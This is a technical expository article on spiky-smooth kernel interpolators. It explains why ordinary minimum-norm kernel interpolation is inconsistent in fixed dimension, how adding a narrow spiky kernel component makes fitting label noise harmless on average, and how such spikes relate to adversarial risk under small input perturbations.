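# Spiky-smooth kernel interpolators: how they fit label noise harmlessly on average, and what that costs under small input perturbations

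## Fitting noisy data exactly, and two ways to measure the error

A spiky-smooth kernel interpolator is a regression estimator that fits every noisy training label exactly but still predicts, on average, almost as well as an estimator that smooths the noise away. It follows a smooth curve except for a very narrow spike at each training point. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues proposed the construction in *Mind the spikes* (2023). They were motivated by neural networks, which often predict well despite reaching near-zero training error on noisy data, contrary to the older statistical expectation that a model that fits noise will predict badly.

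A spike of negligible width adds almost nothing to the average error, however tall it is. But if someone can shift a test input slightly before the estimator makes its prediction, a nearby spike may greatly affect that prediction, and capturing this effect requires a different measure of error.

### The regression model

The data are n independent pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), all drawn from the model

Y = f∗(X) + ξ.

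Here X is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, f∗ is the unknown true regression function (the average label at each input), and ξ is the label noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) make the usual assumption that the density of the inputs has an upper bound and a positive lower bound, so no region of the cube stays empty as the sample grows. They also assume the noise is Gaussian or has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

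An estimator f̂ is any rule that turns the sample into a function. It is an interpolator if f̂(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every i, noise included, and a delta-interpolator if it comes within δ of every label. Exact interpolation is an idealisation, so Haas and colleagues also study estimators that merely overfit, meaning that their mean squared training error is below σ² by a constant fraction. The best possible predictor, f∗, has a training error of about σ², so an estimator with an error well below that has fitted some of the noise.

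The excess risk of an estimator is its mean squared distance from the truth at a fresh random input:

R(f̂) = E[(f̂(X) − f∗(X))²].

Excess risk compares the prediction with f∗(X) rather than with a fresh noisy label, which would add an irreducible σ² to every estimator's error. An estimator is consistent if its excess risk tends to zero as n grows. Haas and colleagues require this convergence in probability over draws of the training set. A slightly different condition, consistency in expectation, requires the average excess risk over training sets to tend to zero. Overfitting is benign when an estimator interpolates noisy labels and is still consistent. This is only puzzling because the labels are noisy. With σ = 0, an interpolator passes through exact values of f∗, which is ordinary numerical interpolation.

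Fixed dimension means that d stays constant while n goes to infinity. The distance from a typical training point to its nearest neighbour is then of order n^(−1/d), which shrinks to zero. Eventually every training point has close neighbours with almost the same true value but independent noise, so an interpolator must take quite different values at almost the same place. In the high-dimensional setting, d grows with n and the points can stay far apart. For example, a thousand points have a typical spacing of about 0.001 when d = 1 and about 0.5 when d = 10. Earlier proofs that minimum-norm interpolants can be consistent assumed this high-dimensional setting. In fixed dimension, minimum-norm interpolants with standard kernels are inconsistent, and Haas and colleagues argue that consistency depends more on the smoothness of the estimator than on the dimension.

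### Kernels, with and without regularization

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe a kernel as a function of two inputs that returns their similarity. The Laplace kernel is a simple case:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖ / h).

It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a scale set by the bandwidth h. The Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance instead, which rounds off the sharp peak at distance zero. A kernel must also be positive definite, meaning that for any inputs x₁, …, xₘ and any weights c₁, …, cₘ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is never negative.

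Every kernel comes with its own space of functions. Hold one argument fixed at x and the kernel becomes a bump centred at x. Add up finitely many such bumps with positive or negative weights, include the limits of these sums, and the result is the kernel's function space (the technical name is reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The squared norm of a finite sum f = Σ cᵢk(·, xᵢ) is that same double sum,

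‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and positive definiteness guarantees that it is never negative. The norm grows with the size of the function and also with its roughness. One can see the second effect from an inequality that holds for any kernel with k(x, x) = 1:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

A function with a small norm cannot change much between two similar inputs. With the Laplace kernel at h = 1, two inputs 0.001 apart have a similarity of about 0.999. If their labels are +1 and −1, any function in the space that fits both has a squared norm of at least about 2,000, whereas about 1 would be enough if both labels were +1. Fitting different labels at close neighbours therefore requires a large norm, and in fixed dimension noisy data contain more and more such pairs as the sample grows.

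Kernel ridge regression strikes a bargain between fit and norm. It chooses the function that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the regularization constant λ > 0 sets the price of roughness. The search runs over a space that is usually infinite-dimensional, yet the solution is always a weighted sum of the n bumps at the training points. It has the closed form

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

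K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, k(x) is the vector of similarities between x and each training input, and y is the vector of labels. With a single training point and k(x, x) = 1, the fitted value at that point is y/(1 + λ). Ridge regression therefore pulls the curve away from the label and does not interpolate.

Now let λ shrink to zero. Kanagawa and colleagues divide the objective by λ, which leaves the norm with weight 1 and gives the squared errors a weight of 1/(nλ). That weight grows without limit, until any misfit at all is too expensive and the error term has become a hard constraint. What remains is the problem of finding the function with the smallest norm among those that satisfy f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for all i. Its solution is the minimum-norm interpolant, also called ridgeless kernel regression:

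f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

provided that K is invertible. Kanagawa and colleagues call it the smoothest interpolant in the space. "Smoothest" here is relative to the kernel's own norm, so a change of kernel changes which interpolant wins. The spiky-smooth kernel exploits exactly this freedom.

### Sobolev norms

To compare estimators from different kernels one needs a measure of roughness that does not depend on the kernel. The Sobolev norm serves the purpose. For a whole number s, the squared Sobolev norm of order s adds up the integrals of the squares of f and of all its partial derivatives up to order s. In one dimension with s = 1 this is just

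∫ f(x)² dx + ∫ f′(x)² dx.

The derivatives may be weak derivatives, which allows the function to have isolated corners. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses an equivalent definition through the Fourier transform, which weights the squared amplitude at frequency ω by (1 + |ω|²)ˢ. This definition also works for fractional s, and it shows why rapid wiggles make the norm large.

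For a triangular spike of height 1 and half-width w, the integral of the square is 2w/3 and the integral of the squared slope is 2/w. When w = 0.0001, the first is below 0.0001 and the second is 20,000. The spike therefore barely changes the excess risk, which is an integral of the first kind, but it makes the Sobolev norm very large because that norm also includes the squared slope.

Many familiar kernels have function spaces of this type. The Matérn kernels are a family with a smoothness parameter α, and the Laplace kernel is the member with α = 1/2. Their function spaces are Sobolev spaces of order s = α + d/2, at least when s is a whole number, and the kernel's norm agrees with the Sobolev norm up to constant factors. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, s = 1. The order must exceed d/2. At lower orders, a function can reach any value at a single point with almost no increase in its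 norm, so requiring it to interpolate would not constrain it. The neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks, also typically has a Sobolev function space when the network uses the ReLU activation. Haas and colleagues point out that two kernels whose norms agree up to constant factors can still differ arbitrarily in how well their interpolants predict.

### Adversarial risk

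The second measure of error lets an adversary move the test input. Write B(X, r) for the ball of radius r around X, cut off at the edges of the cube. The adversarial risk is

R_r(f̂) = E[ sup over x′ in B(X, r) of (f̂(x′) − f∗(X))² ],

with the expectation over the training sample and over the test input X. The training data stay clean; only future inputs are under attack. Hou and colleagues use Euclidean balls, and Peng and Yang allow other norms as well.

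At r = 0 the adversary cannot move the input, so the adversarial risk equals the excess risk. Once r exceeds the diameter of the cube, the adversary can choose any input, and the adversarial risk is the worst error over the whole cube. For values of r in between, it is the worst error in the neighbourhood of an input, averaged over inputs.

To pick the most damaging x′, the adversary must know both f̂ and f∗, though not the noisy label that will come with the test input. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, concede that a real attacker may know less, in which case the adversarial risk describes the worst possible degradation and not a likely one. They also compare their definition with two alternatives. The first lets the adversary know the label too, which raises the risk by at most a noise term, up to constants. The second is the objective behind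 TRADES, a widely used method for training robust models, which adds the ordinary prediction error to the largest change in the prediction within the ball. For squared error, with equal weight on the two parts, the adversarial risk lies between one fifth of that objective and twice it, once the noise variance is subtracted from the objective. The risk therefore tends to zero exactly when the objective minus the noise variance does.

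Adversarial risk compares the prediction at x′ with the truth at X, so it also counts the target's own variation within the ball. Suppose that d = 1, f∗(x) = x and r = 0.01. A perfect estimator, f̂ = f∗, still has an adversarial risk of 0.0001, because the adversary can always move the input by 0.01 and the prediction moves with it. That prediction is correct for x′, but it counts as wrong because the definition takes X to be the real input and x′ a corrupted copy.

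Peng and Yang separate the two contributions by adding and subtracting f∗(x′), which gives

R_r(f̂) ≤ 2 E[ sup (f̂(x′) − f∗(x′))² ] + 2 E[ sup (f∗(x′) − f∗(X))² ],

where both suprema run over the ball. The first term is the estimator's local worst-case error. The second has nothing to do with the estimator. The same split appears in the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which the worst-case risk over a class of target functions can shrink. For targets of Hölder smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives, with fractions allowed) Peng and Yang prove that the rate is

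r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The second term is the classical rate without an adversary, and the first comes from the change in the target function when the input is perturbed. Their earlier paper, *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), found the same additive form for the largest error over all inputs, and Hou and colleagues obtain the same formula for Sobolev classes, with s in place of β. This sum is the fair benchmark for an interpolator, because only risk above it can be attributed to fitting the noise.

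### A thousand points of pure noise

For example, suppose we draw n = 1,000 points uniformly from [0, 1], the true function is zero everywhere, and the labels have Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Since the true function is zero, the adversarial risk is the expected largest value of f̂(x′)² within distance r of a random point.

The best estimator is the constant zero. Its excess risk is zero, its adversarial risk is zero at every radius, and its training error is about 1. An interpolator has to move away from zero at each of the thousand training points to match the noisy labels. Around 317 of the labels lie further than 1 from the truth and around 46 lie further than 2, while neighbouring points are on average 0.001 apart. At r = 1 the adversary can reach every training point and pick the label furthest from zero, so the adversarial risk of any interpolator is at least about 12, even if its excess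 risk is zero. That is a large perturbation, and the radii of interest are comparable to the average gap of 0.001 or well below it.

Peng and Yang use the same zero function on the same interval to show how much the two measures can differ. They consider an estimator that is wrong only at about eⁿ equally spaced points. These points have total length zero, so they add nothing to the excess risk. But an adversary with radius r = e⁻ⁿ can always reach one of them, so the adversarial risk never converges. That estimator is wrong at exponentially many points, whereas an interpolator has to be wrong only at the n training points, and the region where it is wrong around each may be very narrow. The example therefore leaves open what the spikes of a consistent interpolator imply for small perturbations of the input, and whether any interpolator, from a kernel or otherwise, can avoid them.

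## Why ordinary kernel interpolators fail in fixed dimension

Take the thousand points of pure noise again and join each point to the next with a straight line. The excess risk of this interpolator is easy to work out by hand. Between two neighbours with noisy labels ξ₁ and ξ₂, its value a fraction t of the way across the gap is

(1 − t)ξ₁ + tξ₂.

The labels are independent with mean zero, so the cross term vanishes on average and the expected squared value is σ²((1 − t)² + t²). Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives

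σ²(1/3 + 1/3) = (2/3)σ².

The excess risk does not depend on the length of the gap. With σ = 1, it is about 0.67 for either a thousand points or a million. If the true function is smooth but not zero, the lines approximate it more closely as the gaps shrink, but the noise still adds about 0.67 to the risk.

We can also estimate this error by adding up each label's contribution. Each noisy label lifts the curve into a triangular hat with a half-width of about 1/n. By the earlier formula for a triangular spike, each label contributes about 2σ²/(3n), so n labels contribute (2/3)σ². Doubling the sample halves the width of each hat but doubles the number of hats, so the total error stays about the same. Several proofs below use versions of this sum.

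Straight lines are what the Laplace kernel produces in one dimension once the data are dense. Up to a constant factor, its squared norm is

∫ f(x)² dx + h² ∫ f′(x)² dx,

where h is the bandwidth. Between two training points, the minimum-norm interpolant minimises this quantity with both ends fixed, so it solves f″ = f/h². Across a gap much shorter than h the curve has no room to bend. With h fixed, more data means shorter gaps, and the excess risk of the Laplace interpolant tends to (2/3)σ² in the case of pure noise.

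### Tuning the bandwidth does not help

If the gap is much longer than h, the solution of f″ = f/h² behaves differently: it drops towards zero soon after leaving a training point and only rises again near the next one. So perhaps one could let h shrink with n and make the hats narrow. For equally spaced points, with u the gap divided by h, the contribution of the noise becomes

σ² (coth(u)/u − 1/sinh²(u)),

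which starts at (2/3)σ² for small u and falls like σ²/u for large u. But the curve drops towards zero whatever the labels are, so it loses the signal along with the noise. Suppose that the true function equals 1 everywhere and σ = 1:

| Gap divided by bandwidth | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
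| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| very large | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best bandwidth leaves an excess risk of about 0.50. Since only the ratio of gap to bandwidth matters, this figure does not improve with n. (If the true function were zero there would be no signal to lose, and a sufficiently narrow kernel would be consistent. This is why theorems that allow any bandwidth assume a true function that is not identically zero.)

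Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that the Laplace kernel has this problem with random inputs as well. They assume an odd dimension d, inputs in the unit ball with a density between two positive constants, a smooth true function f∗ that is not identically zero, and noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk then exceeds a positive constant for all bandwidths simultaneously, so choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation, or even with full knowledge of f∗, does not make the method consistent.

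Rakhlin and Zhai's proof splits into two cases at a bandwidth of order n^(−1/d), the typical spacing between neighbours. For wider kernels, the estimator differs from the truth by exactly 1 at every training point, and its norm is too small for that difference to disappear quickly away from the point. For narrower kernels, the squared size of the interpolant is at most two thirds of that of f∗, so the two functions cannot be close. Rakhlin and Zhai also mention the link to linear interpolation in one dimension, but they state it for narrow kernels, whereas by the equation above it applies to wide ones.

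The restriction to odd dimensions comes from the method. In odd dimensions, the Laplace norm is a Sobolev norm of integer order (d + 1)/2, so it depends only on ordinary derivatives.

### From the Laplace kernel to other kernels

Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removed the restriction on dimension and extended the result to kernels whose function space is a Sobolev space of order s, fractional orders included, as long as

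d/2 < s < 3d/4.

The noise is now Gaussian, the inputs again have a density bounded above and below, and f∗ is smooth and not identically zero. With probability 1 − O(1/n), the lower bound holds simultaneously for all bandwidths below 1. The theorem covers the Laplace kernel only in three or more dimensions, because (d + 1)/2 is below 3d/4 only when d > 2.

The upper limit on s comes from pairs of training points that lie very close together. Among a thousand uniform points on the unit interval, the closest pair is about 0.000001 apart, a thousandth of the typical gap. We can bound the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant by putting a bump on each training point, about as wide as the distance δ to its nearest neighbour. The bump's squared norm is of order δ^(d − 2s), which is very large for a close pair when s is large. For small δ, the chance of a neighbour within distance δ is proportional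 to nδᵈ, so the squared norm of a bump has a finite mean only if s < d and a finite variance only if s < 3d/4.

Buchholz uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix instead of explicit bumps but reaches the same limit. He thinks the argument could probably be extended to s < d, but regards the barrier at d as more fundamental because beyond it the norm is determined by the closest pair of points rather than the average spacing. He conjectures that smoother kernels are inconsistent too.

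*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) studies translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs. It fixes the inputs on a regular grid, so no pairs are unusually close. Under assumptions on the kernel's Fourier spectrum, the interpolant does not converge to the truth for any non-zero regression function, even if the bandwidth depends on the data. The result is limited to grid inputs, which random sampling never produces.

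Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, return to random inputs and obtain a slightly weaker conclusion for a much larger class of kernels. They decompose the kernel into a sequence of orthogonal functions, typically rougher and rougher, each with an eigenvalue that is smaller the more that function adds to the norm. They assume that

- the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−β) for some β > 1;
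- the kernel's embedding index equals 1/β, a technical condition that holds, for example, if the orthogonal functions have a common bound;
- the kernel is Hölder continuous;
- the noise variance is at least σ² > 0 at almost every input.

Sobolev spaces of every order s > d/2 qualify, with β = 2s/d, and so do neural tangent kernels on the sphere. When the conditions hold, for any ε > 0 and all large enough n, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε), with high probability over the inputs.

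In ridge regression, lowering the ridge λ can only increase the error due to noise, and for moderate λ that error is about σ²λ^(−1/β)/n. Li and colleagues show that this approximation still holds when λ is as small as n^(−β + ε), where it gives σ²n^(−ε/β), which is almost constant. It would be exactly constant at λ = n^(−β), but the approximation does not extend to that value. They point out that the theorem does not establish inconsistency, because how large n must be depends on ε. For example, an excess risk of 1/log n tends to zero and still satisfies the bound for every ε.

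Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, drops the assumption of Hölder continuity and also measures the error in stronger norms. For a Sobolev kernel of order s and any t between 0 and s, if f∗ has a finite Sobolev norm of order t, the squared error in that norm grows at least like n^(2t/d − ε). The bound allows the error to decay slowly at t = 0, but the error must diverge for any t > 0. The growth rate matches that of hats with constant height and width n^(−1/d), since taking t derivatives multiplies the squared size of such a hat by n^(2t/d).

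The results so far for random inputs don't cover the Gaussian kernel, because its eigenvalues decay faster than any power of i. This faster decay makes overfitting worse. Researchers call overfitting tempered if the excess risk settles at a positive constant and catastrophic if it diverges. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng et al., 2024) shows that overfitting is catastrophic for the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay exponentially, but not for the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues decay polynomially.

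Shrinking the Gaussian bandwidth as n grows does not make the estimator consistent either. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the outcome depends on how fast the bandwidth shrinks relative to the typical spacing between points. If it shrinks more slowly, the excess risk diverges. If it shrinks faster, the estimator ends up no better than always predicting zero. If it shrinks at a comparable rate, the risk stays bounded but does not vanish, and with enough noise the estimator is worse than always predicting zero. These conclusions come from a risk formula that treats the kernel's orthogonal functions as if they were Gaussian random variables. Simulations support this substitution, but the argument is not a proof about the estimator itself.

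### Fitting only part of the noise

So far every estimator has been an exact minimum-norm interpolant, possibly with a tuned bandwidth. In practice training usually stops before the error reaches zero, and the result need not have the smallest possible norm. The main inconsistency theorem of Haas and colleagues covers this broader case with two conditions. Condition O (for overfitting) requires a training error below the noise level by a constant fraction:

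(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ (1 − c_fit) σ²,

where c_fit is a constant above 0 and at most 1. At c_fit = 1 this means exact interpolation. Condition N (for norm) requires a norm comparable to that of the minimum-norm interpolant f_min of the same data:

‖f‖ ≤ C_norm ‖f_min‖,

where C_norm is any fixed positive constant.

The remaining assumptions are those of Buchholz. The kernel's function space is a Sobolev space of order s with d/2 < s < 3d/4, the inputs have a density bounded above and below on a bounded domain with a reasonably regular boundary, the noise is Gaussian, and f∗ is smooth, not identically zero, and vanishes near the boundary. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all sufficiently large n and with probability 1 − O(1/n), every function f in the space that satisfies both O and N has

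excess risk ≥ cσ².

The theorem applies regardless of how f is found. A single draw of the data rules out all such functions at once, including any constructed with knowledge of the truth.

The new ingredient in the proof is a lemma about the noise. Let uᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f∗(xᵢ) be the estimator's deviation from the truth at the i-th training point, so that the training error is the average of (ξᵢ − uᵢ)². Suppose that |uᵢ| is at most some small η at all but a small fraction of the points. At these points the squared residual is at least ξᵢ² − 2η|ξᵢ|, so almost all of their noise remains in the training error. To satisfy O, the estimator would have to remove a constant fraction of the sample's total squared noise at the few remaining points.

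The few largest label deviations carry too little of the noise for fitting them alone to reduce the training error much. Among a thousand Gaussian labels, the ten largest deviations carry only about 8% of the total squared noise. To halve the training error, an estimator that matches the truth everywhere else must differ from it at about 124 points or more, and by at least 1.5 standard deviations at nearly all of them. In general, under condition O, |uᵢ| must exceed a fixed η at a constant fraction of the training points.

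Condition N limits how narrow the deviations can be. The bumps from the previous subsection, with a typical width of n^(−1/d), have a squared norm of order n^((2s − d)/d) each and n^(2s/d) in total. The minimum-norm interpolant's squared norm cannot exceed that total, so by condition N the squared norm of f is at most a constant multiple of it. The average per training point is therefore at most of order n^((2s − d)/d). Only a small fraction of the points can have a much larger share, so most of the points where f is far from f∗ have a share of about that size.

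A deviation of height η with that share cannot be much narrower than n^(−1/d), because narrowing it would increase its norm. Around each of these points, then, the error stays above η/2 throughout a ball with a radius of order n^(−1/d) and a volume of order 1/n. Each ball contributes at least a constant times η²/n to the excess risk. There are of order n of them, so the contributions add up to a constant, just as the hats did in one dimension. (This argument works for bandwidths that are not too small. For very small bandwidths Haas and colleagues show, as Rakhlin and Zhai did, that the interpolant is too close to zero between the training points.)

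Both conditions are needed. Well-tuned kernel ridge regression satisfies N but not O, and it converges at the optimal rate. Spiky-smooth kernels satisfy O but not N.

### Ridge, early stopping and wide neural networks

Condition N holds automatically for the most common ways of fitting a kernel method. Haas and colleagues prove that gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, satisfies N with C_norm = 1 when started from the zero function, for every stopping time t and every ridge penalty λ ≥ 0. They prove the same for ordinary gradient descent. Splitting the labels along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix shows why. A component with eigenvalue μ adds its squared size divided by μ to the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. Stopping early multiplies the fitted component by a factor below 1, and a ridge multiplies it by μ/(μ + nλ), so neither can increase the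 norm.

For these estimators, the theorem's conclusion therefore depends only on training error. An estimator is inconsistent if its stopping time or ridge penalty keeps the training error below the noise level by a constant fraction as n grows.

Haas and colleagues carry the result over to wide neural networks through the neural tangent kernel and the neural network Gaussian process kernel, which describes training of the last layer only. The known results that give the ReLU versions of these kernels Sobolev function spaces hold only on a sphere, so the theorem has to move there first. For inputs on a spherical cap with a density bounded above and below, overfitting is inconsistent for

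- the ReLU neural tangent kernel with biases initialised at zero, at any fixed depth of two or more layers, on spheres of dimension d ≥ 2;
- the ReLU Gaussian process kernel without biases, at any fixed depth of three or more layers, for d ≥ 6.

Since a sufficiently wide trained network behaves like its tangent kernel, a very wide ReLU network that overfits noisy low-dimensional data should not be consistent either. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two-layer networks on the whole sphere, using their slower-than-any-power bound. Both results concern networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features, so they do not cover networks that learn features.

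A separate theorem of Haas and colleagues removes the upper limit on s. It applies to kernels on the sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs and have a Sobolev function space of any order s > d/2. It also lets the size of the noise vary from input to input, provided its variance never falls below σ². For any constant C, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ² whenever

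t > n^(2s/d)/C and λ < C n^(−2s/d).

These thresholds have a natural scale, because the kernel's n-th eigenvalue is of order n^(−2s/d). A ridge smaller than that hardly shrinks any of the n components of the data. With d = 2, s = 3/2 and n = 10,000, n^(−2s/d) is one millionth, so the theorem covers ridges of that order or smaller. The ridge threshold also appears to be tight, because larger ridges, with training run to convergence, give consistency for comparable kernels on ordinary Euclidean domains.

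The proof bounds the error through the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, without using neighbourhoods of training points. This approach has two limitations. The theorem applies only to gradient flow and ridge estimators, not to every function with a moderate norm. It also bounds only the expected excess risk, which could in principle stay large because of rare training sets that produce very large errors. Haas and colleagues believe one could strengthen the result to ordinary inconsistency for Gaussian noise.

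### The limits of the norm condition

The theorem cannot be proved from conditions O and N for all s. The Laplace kernel in one dimension, where s = d = 1, gives a counterexample. For n random points on an interval, the close pairs alone raise the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant to order n² log n, compared with n² for evenly spaced points. We can build another interpolator by adding a triangular spike of half-width 1/(n log n) to f∗ at each training point and joining the labels by a straight line wherever two spikes would overlap. Its squared norm is at most about twice the minimum, so it satisfies N, but its excess risk is about 2σ²/(3 log n), which tends to zero.

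The convergence is extremely slow, but it is enough to show that the theorem does not extend to s = 1. The minimum-norm interpolant on the same data remains inconsistent, with an excess risk of two thirds of the noise variance. Outside the theorem's range, consistency can therefore depend on which function of moderate norm one picks.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to Sobolev norms that raise derivatives to a power p ≥ 1 other than 2. For these norms, minimum-norm interpolation is no longer a linear problem and kernel methods do not apply. The paper also allows noise that varies with the input and many loss functions besides squared error. The order k of the Sobolev norm must lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is the same range as before. Unlike the result of Haas and colleagues, this one requires exact interpolation.

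Their proof uses the explicit bumps and then looks for training points that are both noisy and well separated from the others. It also shows how the bound depends on the norm. If an interpolator's norm is at most Γ times the minimum, where Γ ≥ 1, then for squared error its excess risk is at least

C · Γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

with C independent of n. With p = 2, d = 3 and k = 2, the exponent is −6, so an interpolator with twice the minimum norm could have an excess risk 64 times smaller without contradicting the theorem. The same trade-off follows from making each spike narrower. Reducing the width by a factor of 4 multiplies the squared norm of a spike by 4 in this case, which doubles the norm, and divides its volume by 64.

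None of these theorems gives a useful value for the constant in higher dimensions. Haas and colleagues note that, according to some earlier work, the constant shrinks as d grows for particular sequences of kernels, and that they cannot easily determine how it depends on d with their own method. A lower bound that holds for every fixed d may therefore be very small at d = 20.

The conclusion can change when d grows with n. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, study inner-product kernels on the sphere with n of order d^a for a fixed power a. The minimum-norm interpolant is consistent if a is not a whole number and the true function is at least slightly smooth, but inconsistent if a is a whole number. At a = 1.5, for instance, the error from noise falls like n^(−1/3).

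By the bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, an interpolator covered by the theorem can be consistent in fixed dimension only if Γ grows without limit as n increases. Changing the bandwidth of an ordinary kernel does not produce this growth without losing the signal, because the same bandwidth controls how the kernel fits both the signal and the noise.

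## How a spiky-smooth kernel interpolates without harm

A kernel with two bandwidths can separate the two tasks. Haas and colleagues start from an ordinary kernel kₛ, the smooth component, and add a multiple ρ of a much narrower kernel k_γ, the spiky component:

k(x, x′) = kₛ(x, x′) + ρ k_γ(x, x′).

The spiky component can be a Laplace kernel with a very small bandwidth γ. The smooth component must be universal, meaning its function space contains close approximations to every continuous function on a bounded region. The Laplace and Gaussian kernels both qualify. The estimator is the minimum-norm interpolant for the combined kernel.

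### Ridge regression with a spike at each training point

The kernel matrix of the combined kernel is Kₛ + ρK_γ, where Kₛ and K_γ hold the similarities among the training inputs under the two components. Every diagonal entry of K_γ equals 1, because each point coincides with itself. The other entries are exp(−distance/γ), which is almost zero if γ is far smaller than the distance between the two closest training points. K_γ is then nearly the identity matrix, and the weights of the interpolant are

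α = (Kₛ + ρK_γ)⁻¹y ≈ (Kₛ + ρI)⁻¹y.

The right-hand side is the weight vector of kernel ridge regression with the smooth component alone and a ridge of nλ = ρ. At an input away from the training data, all the narrow bumps are negligible, so the prediction is the same as that of ridge regression.

At a training point xᵢ, one narrow bump is at its full height and adds ραᵢ to the prediction. Multiplying the equation for the weights by Kₛ + ρI gives Kₛα + ρα = y, or

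ραᵢ = yᵢ − (Kₛα)ᵢ.

The spike therefore adds exactly the ridge regression residual at that point. Solving for the minimum-norm interpolant computes the residuals and adds the spikes in one step.

Three points are enough to see this in numbers. Suppose that the true function equals 1 everywhere and the training inputs are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with labels 1, 2 and 1, so only the middle label is noisy. Let the smooth component be a Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1, and let ρ = 1 and γ = 0.001. Under the smooth component, neighbours have a similarity of 0.905 and the outer two points a similarity of 0.819. Under the spiky component, the similarity of neighbours is e^(−100), which is zero for all practical purposes. Writing a for the weight of each outer point and b for the weight of the middle one, we have to solve

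2a + 0.905b + 0.819a = 1
0.905a + 2b + 0.905a = 2.

The solution is a = 0.048 and b = 0.957. The smooth part of the estimator takes the values 0.952, 1.043 and 0.952 at the three points, and the spikes add 0.048, 0.957 and 0.048, for totals of 1, 2 and 1. The middle spike fits nearly all of the noise in the middle label.

The spike is also very narrow. It shrinks from 0.957 at the middle point to 0.352 at a distance of 0.001 and 0.006 at a distance of 0.005. Halfway between the first two points, at 0.45, the estimator predicts 0.996. The ordinary Laplace interpolant of the same labels predicts 1.498 there, because it rises almost linearly from 1 to 2.

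Changing ρ does not affect the fit to the labels, but it decides how much of each label the smooth part absorbs:

| ρ | Smooth part at the outer points | Smooth part at the middle point | Height of the middle spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

With ρ = 0.01, the smooth part follows the noise almost as closely as an ordinary interpolant. With ρ = 10, it shrinks towards zero and loses most of the signal. Haas and colleagues call ρ a quasi-regularization because it acts like a ridge penalty even though the estimator interpolates. The training error is zero in every row of the table, so choosing ρ requires held-out data, as choosing a ridge penalty usually does.

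Haas and colleagues tested both parameters on 1,000 noisy points from a two-dimensional sphere, with a noise variance of 0.5. Narrowing the spikes always lowered the excess risk, until the improvement levelled off. The choice of ρ mattered a great deal, and they recommend using the best ridge for the smooth component. When both components were Gaussian kernels, spikes that were too wide led to catastrophic overfitting, but with sufficiently narrow spikes and a well-tuned ρ, the Gaussian version did better than the Laplace version. A more complicated target function raised the errors and lowered the best ρ, but did not change these conclusions.

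### The consistency theorem

Haas and colleagues prove that the spiky-smooth interpolant is consistent for a very broad class of distributions. The labels need a finite second moment, and the inputs must not pile up: the probability of a ball of radius t may be at most of order t^β for some β > 0. The theorem does not assume that f∗ is smooth or even continuous. If the inputs have a bounded density, a Laplace kernel is narrow enough as the spiky component when, for some α > 0,

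γₙ ≤ n^(−(2+α)/d) / ((9/4 + α/2) ln n).

For n = 1,000 and α close to zero, this allows a bandwidth of about 0.00000006 in one dimension and about 0.016 in ten. These values are sufficient for the proof, but consistency may not require spikes this narrow.

The proof compares the interpolant with ridge regression. Two training points lie within distance δ of each other with probability of order δᵈ, and there are about n²/2 pairs. At δ = n^(−(2+α)/d), the chance that any pair is closer than δ is therefore at most of order n^(−α). If no pair is that close, the bound on γₙ keeps every off-diagonal entry of K_γ below n^(−(9/4 + α/2)), so the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to less than n^(−5/4).

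By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. So all eigenvalues of K_γ are within n^(−5/4) of 1, and replacing K_γ by the identity hardly changes the weights. The proof bounds the remaining contribution, which comes from the spikes themselves, by a term of order 1/n.

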